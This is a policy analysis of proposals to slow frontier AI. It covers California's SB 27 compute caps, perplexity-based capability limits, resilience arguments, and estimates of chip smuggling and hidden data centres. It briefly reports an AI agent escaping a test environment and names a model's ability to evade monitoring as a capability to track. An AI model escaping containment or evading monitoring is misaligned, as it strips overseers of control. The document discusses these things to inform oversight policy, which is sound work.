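On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. State Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would make two of the AI Futures Project's ideas mandatory. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

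From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait before using a new frontier model in that work. While waiting, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill's current text leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

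The cap would slow research immediately. The delay would matter more once AI systems did most of the research, because developers would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the rate of progress or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they are open about the bill's faults. Their main worry is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just below that threshold might outperform an older, larger one that had completed its waiting period.

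Enforcement would also be weak at first. Developers would publish monthly reports on their compute, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to count its operations. Start-ups outside the rule could use the newest models for AI research and pass the results back to the large companies. The attorney general could seek daily fines of up to $1 million for each violation or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever was higher.

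Even the April start may be late, since one of the group's own members gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

SB 27 also has to become law. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and a draft federal law could override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27 but would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried more about officials applying it badly. SB 27 is more moderate than SB 11, a separate bill that he reports legislators introduced for an outright moratorium.

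### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, regardless of how much compute it uses. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They said OpenAI had already lost ground to competitors by pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped a test environment. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

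Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test, then:

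loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI runs the test on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to go below a set loss until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He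 argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so the measure should remain useful even if AI takes over the research.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

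Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

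In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to test how much progress could continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies facing a cap would probably put more effort into methods it did not restrict.

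Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each company tests its models on its own private code. Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. This lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token and would make its models appear closer to a shared limit than they were. Measuring the loss per character on a common set of texts would largely make scores comparable, but it would not solve Kaplan's three problems.

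Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a check missing from both OpenAI essays.

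## The case for building defences and spreading effort across threats

People who would not prioritise a freeze make two separate arguments. The first is that restrictions on AI will probably fail, so governments should prepare society to withstand the harm. The second is that extinction by AI is speculative, whereas nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are known dangers that compete for the same money and attention. A person can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, someone who fears superintelligence may still doubt that chip controls would last.

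### Why controls might be brittle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect humans to stay in control of AI and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. If they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable AI would do more harm than good.

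Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains why they also doubt that such measures would work. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no such physical bottleneck. The methods are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that if export controls and limits on releases gain only a few months, governments should use that time to prepare.

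They call this kind of control brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and a society that had trusted it would have few other defences.

Much of this argument concerns keeping existing models away from attackers, so it works less well against a global freeze. A freeze would prevent anyone from training the more dangerous model, leaving nothing to leak or copy. AI also has something of a physical bottleneck, because a handful of companies control the production of advanced chips. But the point about cheaper training applies fully to a freeze, because better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on compute.

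Kapoor and Narayanan would require strong justification for rules that act on anticipated harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A freeze clearly does the first two but need not do the third, since legislatures could debate and ratify a treaty.

They also point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example is a good warning about restricting software or research, but it is less relevant to chips, which nobody can copy at home.

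By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on how far AI could change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative, expect rapid improvement and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote, though they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They accept that slowing down can "buy valuable time", but object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe. They write that resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central.

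### What the defences would be

Resilience here means the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example from cybersecurity. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, governments did not ban computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster. Some of the testing tools were already far better than any person at finding flaws. Attackers could download them too, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

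Kapoor and Narayanan would extend this protection to schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices. Experts would test these systems by attacking them with AI, and rewards for reporting flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, with or without AI. The need is pressing because operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) describes a project, begun in September, to find ways of protecting life-saving services from AI-driven cyberattacks.

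Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defences against biological attacks on the steps that follow any advice from a chatbot, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders, authorities could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to misuse AI to find the gaps. These measures would also hinder a terrorist who never used AI, but would not protect against a natural outbreak.

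Other defences, such as monitoring that spots unfamiliar infections early, would help whether an outbreak starts in a laboratory or an animal market. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers disease monitoring and emergency response as well as DNA screening, and uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring.

This overlap is the best reason to start with defences. Spending on disease monitoring would still save lives if superintelligence never arrived, whereas a freeze would have achieved little at great expense. The overlap is limited, however, because neither software repairs nor DNA screening would do much about climate change.

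### Where defence could fail

MIRI replies that some attacks could be much cheaper than any defence against them. A group that engineered a contagious virus would have to succeed only once, while governments would have to protect billions of people. Cybersecurity is a poor guide here because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

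Speed is another problem. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers can use a new AI ability at once, while slow adoption delays its benefits. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), AI's ability in cybersecurity doubles about every five months. At that rate it would grow nearly 30-fold in two years. That is not much time for a government to pass a law, fund it and upgrade thousands of hospitals.

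These defences are also designed mainly against people who misuse AI. MIRI most fears a superintelligence that acts on its own goals, and such a system could find weaknesses the defenders missed. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure, one of which explicitly assumes that AI remains under human control. If that assumption is wrong, better hospitals and safer software might not be enough. One critic's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness, but argues that they understate AI's impact.

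Resilience also requires competent government. Legislatures would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to warn thousands of local organisations. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of preparations for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are gloomier in their 2026 essay. They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. They suspect that restrictions tempt politicians because a president can impose them quickly and companies bear the burden. But a treaty with China would need capable government too, so this weakness counts against both policies.

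A government can do both. Fist and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They recommend investing now in resilience and in the technology to verify a future agreement, because both would be worth having even if the worst risks never appeared. Under their plan, if AI research later crossed a danger threshold, companies would move staff and compute from the riskiest work to defence and safety. MIRI would object that waiting for a threshold leaves too little time.

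### The charge of neglect

The second argument, in its strongest form, is that governments have limited money, expertise and diplomatic goodwill, and might save more lives, with more certainty, by using them on known threats. This argument applies whether or not chip controls would work. Nuclear weapons already exist, pandemics have killed millions and the climate is warming, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. A treaty as demanding as MIRI's would take years of negotiation between the powers whose cooperation is also needed on arms control and disease.

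Several critics also complain that fear of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. The science writer Philip Ball argues this in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), and adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he attributes the story of extinction to the industry itself. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calls worry about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst. Marketing may explain some statements by company executives, but it doesn't explain MIRI's position, because the treaty MIRI proposes would destroy much of the industry's expected revenue.

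In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, suggests that nuclear winter is a better analogy than nuclear war, because AI is more likely to do damage through long chains of disruption than all at once. It cites disinformation and political polarisation as harms already under way, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour in the nuclear arms race.

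In *Book Review* (2025), on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* forecast, tells people who say the real danger lies elsewhere that both dangers can be real. He is right, but a government with one budget still has to decide how to divide it. That decision depends on how large each risk is, how cheaply governments can reduce it, and whether concern about AI really takes attention from other risks.

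Others doubt that the risk is real. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the fear as the latest in a series of mistaken panics, including a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. Failed forecasts are a reason to examine new warnings carefully, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The famine forecasts failed partly because plant breeders and farmers greatly increased harvests. And the record could never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

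### Is it Pascal's wager?

Critics sometimes compare the case for stopping AI to an argument by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, published in 1670. Pascal argued that even a doubter should believe in God. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, the believer has given up only a little. With p as the probability that God exists:

expected value of belief = p × (infinite gain) − (small cost) = infinity, for any p above zero

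If a possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough for it to outweigh finite benefits, which is why many people distrust Pascal's wager. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies the same reasoning to AI, asking how probable humanity's destruction must be to outweigh the technology's benefits.

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* finds two faults in arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, such as one in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros). People cannot judge probabilities that small, and anyone who takes one such possibility seriously must also consider countless others that are equally unlikely, some of which would be reasons to do the opposite.

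In a world of 8 billion people, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. One chance in a sextillion amounts to far less than a billionth of one death, so it matters only if we add an enormous number of future lives. The comparison with Pascal therefore fits the argument that the future is so valuable that any reduction in extinction risk, however tiny, outweighs everything else, but it does not fit MIRI's 10 per cent argument.

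A high risk still doesn't prove that acting is worthwhile. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what counts is the chance that an action changes the outcome. (In a "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet in return for a fantastic reward, and the tiny chance that the promise is true seems to justify paying.) Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, a freeze would halve it, and a campaign raises the chance of a freeze by one percentage point. The campaign then reduces the risk of extinction by:

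0.10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000

That is a small chance, but safety regulators regularly act on smaller ones. If 10,000 campaigners shared the credit equally, each would account for one chance in 20 million, which is comparable to the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. A commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* adds that the debate is often about what governments should do, and the individual's share is irrelevant to them.

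The critics have a stronger argument when they question the 10 per cent estimate. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the benefit in this example would shrink a thousandfold. A freeze also has greater downsides than Pascal's wager, because it would delay useful AI and could create dangers of its own.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

One of those dangers is that governments would abuse the controls. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave an early version of this warning in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment.

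Kapoor and Narayanan fear that state powers would keep growing. A government that began by controlling chips might find that insufficient and go on to restrict open-weight models, the release of new ones and the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of control where they would stop. The proposals for a freeze give some grounds for this worry, because MIRI's treaty already restricts research and the pause button would lower its ceiling on computing as algorithms improve.

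Alexander's reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), defends Plan A, which would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. He compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages but haven't produced a police state. Chip factories are also fewer and easier to inspect. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the most heavily regulated 5 per cent, and might raise chip prices by a few per cent. He adds that the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chip buyers and independent testing of chips in January 2026, with little protest.

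Ordinary users would keep their phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might have to tax the devices or require them to use chips that cannot train AI.

Alexander admits that Plan A would mean a real loss of freedom, because it would ban new open-weight models after 2030. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research so that others could build comparable models. He warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

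His defence doesn't extend easily to MIRI's freeze. The medicine comparison covers factories and warehouses, but MIRI's treaty would also require governments to interview and audit scientists. Governments would watch this small profession closely so that nobody has to monitor the public's home computers later.

On concentrated power, Alexander and MIRI both reply that the present race is worse. Alexander expects it to end with one company far ahead, perhaps merged with or seized by its government, whereas Plan A aims for 10 to 15 companies of similar ability in three to five countries. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think the powers needed for a freeze are less dangerous than letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence.

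Yet MIRI itself rates the risk of lasting tyranny or similar lock-in as "medium" under a halt, the same as when governments leave AI to private companies. A freeze could also protect today's leading AI developers, because they could keep running their existing models while newcomers would struggle to train comparable ones.

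## Can governments find the chips?

A freeze can restrain only the chips its enforcers know about, and its supporters and critics disagree about how many chips the enforcers would miss. No government has tried to list the world's AI chips. The closest test so far is the American ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Smugglers have violated it on a large scale.

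### Smuggling to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's AI compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each stage. To estimate diversion from the supply chain, its analysts started with 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for unreported smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents,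 with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The scaling depends on what share of smuggling is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It based this on detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and about 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Rates for some other illicit trades are lower, but investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments. The same reported cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80.

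Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by a range for each dealer's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It then assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The resulting median was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

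The final figure averages the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because five of the 12 cases provide evidence for both. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the combined interval is too narrow.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. In one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that sent it on to China. The prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the hardware reached China.

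In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended its figures to 2025.

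| Estimate, in H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures don't add up to its total because they are medians.) The estimates are closer in numbers of physical chips, with 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining gap is because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and faster models. But the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale figure.

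### From export controls to a treaty

The United States has to enforce its export controls from outside China, where trade in the chips is legal and companies are eager to buy them. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, China would be a party and would admit inspectors. The rate of smuggling in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the rate under a treaty.

Chips that have already been smuggled would still be hard to find, because the sales records for many of them lead to a front company in another country. Inspectors would depend heavily on China's declaration, which the United States could not check well. If Beijing declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that could be true, but Epoch AI's estimate would also allow for a real total of 660,000, with 260,000 kept back. In a single cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those 260,000 could finish a training run of 10^24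 FLOP in under three hours and one of 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling anyone has proposed, in under four months.

China would have a similar worry about the United States. If the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute hid 1 per cent of their chips, they would be hiding more than 140,000 H100-equivalents.

### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally allowed this in April 2026, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips.

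Rented chips pose a different problem from smuggled ones. Inspectors can learn where rented chips are and who owns them, but may not know who is using them. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't identify the users, because they attribute rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer.

Inspectors at data centres in the treaty's member countries could check every customer's work, wherever the customer lived. Data centres in countries that had not joined would fall outside these inspections. A licensing rule could narrow this gap if suppliers refused to sell chips to any operator that would not identify its customers.

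### From owners to buildings

Most companies would presumably declare their chips if a treaty required it. To estimate how many could still go missing, Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how many outsiders can already trace. Epoch AI's public data connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

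The estimate that a million H100-equivalents might be missing is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its category of other owners by about that amount. It did not add smuggled chips to the dataset until two weeks later.

Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres locates only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, partly because it covers only very large sites. A broader Epoch AI dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in chip clusters in early 2025, and only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Governments could do much better, since they can demand sales and customs records and use their intelligence services.

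Some chips would not be in a working data centre on the day of the count. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million were running, assuming installation takes about three months. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings. Uninstalled chips draw no power and give off no heat, so inspectors would need shipping and storage records to find them.

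### What satellites and electricity meters can detect

If records don't lead investigators to the chips, they can look for the building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off the same amount of heat. Its operator would normally install tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image.

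A site a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to complete a training run, again assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
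|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | cooling towers or large chillers, in greater numbers | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 800 years |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used only 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well under 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

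The detection limit is a level of power use, so the amount of compute that can go undetected at 10 megawatts will grow as newer chips do more work per watt.

Governments could also look for data centres in electricity records. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they are closed. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses use power at about that level. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, and those in a cheating country might refuse or falsify them.

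### Deliberate hiding

These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A government trying to hide one could generate its own electricity, so the site wouldn't appear in the utility's records. It could also disconnect the computers from the internet with little effect on training, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between machines inside the building, where outsiders can't see it anyway. It could also build the site underground. Sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment through the soil, but only from nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Better damping might also keep the sensors from detecting the vibration.

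Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Builders, technicians and suppliers would know about it, and any of them might reveal it.

The chance of detecting a secret project remains a matter of opinion. In a discussion of Plan A, one critic put the chance that spies would expose one at more than 70 per cent, assuming the world had already dismantled its chip industry and was watching closely for cheats. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project thought a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, but was more confident that better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would eventually rule such projects out.

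### Why searching fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the ceiling on training falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of enforcement do. Inspectors track new chips and monitor known ones individually, so a lower ceiling makes this work more expensive but not impossible. As a last resort, they can cut the power to a known data centre, and governments can halt production at a known factory. To find hidden chips under a lower ceiling, however, investigators have to search many more buildings for smaller sites, which show fewer signs from outside.

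A site just small enough to escape satellite detection would need about eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, while a site a tenth that size would exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in four weeks. MIRI also limits clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, which is far too small to detect by satellite or electricity meter, so enforcement at that level would depend almost entirely on records, declarations and informants. Ease of detection is therefore the strongest argument for a high ceiling, although the ceiling would have to come down as algorithms improved, and a violator might link several small sites.

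Hidden chips would gradually fail, which would help inspectors as long as no new chips went missing. The critic who expected spies to succeed also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. A hidden project that could not replace them would shrink unless it had stored spares.

### How much would stay hidden

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo similarly puts about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that owners could declare.

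The missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The lower end of the group's 80 per cent confidence interval for the unmonitored share is 0.1 per cent, which would be 20,000. But Plan A assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, when the same percentages would be 3 million and 200,000. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of that larger stock.

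The 1.5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimates. Applied to the 2025 stock, it comes to less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone. The AI Futures Project could still be right if Beijing declared most of the smuggled chips, if American investigators found them, or if the legal stock grew so much faster that smuggled chips became a small share of the total.

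The group can accept a small hidden share because it calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling of such projects a "current best guess". The calculation also relies on Plan A's design, in which the monitored companies keep adding chips and stay far ahead of any secret rival.

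A freeze would remove much of that protection, because the hidden project could keep advancing while everyone else stopped. One of Plan A's authors made this point about a proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain, writing that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A but might matter a great deal in a world without a chip industry. Under a freeze, then, the number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the percentage of compute they find.

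### Chips that can prove where they are

American authorities have reportedly hidden GPS trackers in selected shipments of servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro to follow those they suspect are being smuggled, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, which draws on a Reuters report. The government has not officially confirmed this. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it is no longer useful once someone finds and removes it.

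A check built into the chip would last longer. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and install it in another device near the server, so the main weakness is that the key could be extracted.

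Automatic location tracking would let inspectors check on chips without visiting, and the owner would reveal only a rough location. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), include it among the methods that depend on the hardware itself, along with alerts when someone uses a chip for an unauthorised purpose. If an owner disconnected a chip, it could not respond, but inspectors would then have a reason to ask where it was. China might also worry that an American manufacturer had kept copies of the chips' cryptographic keys, and could ask for the checks to run on equipment that both sides trusted.

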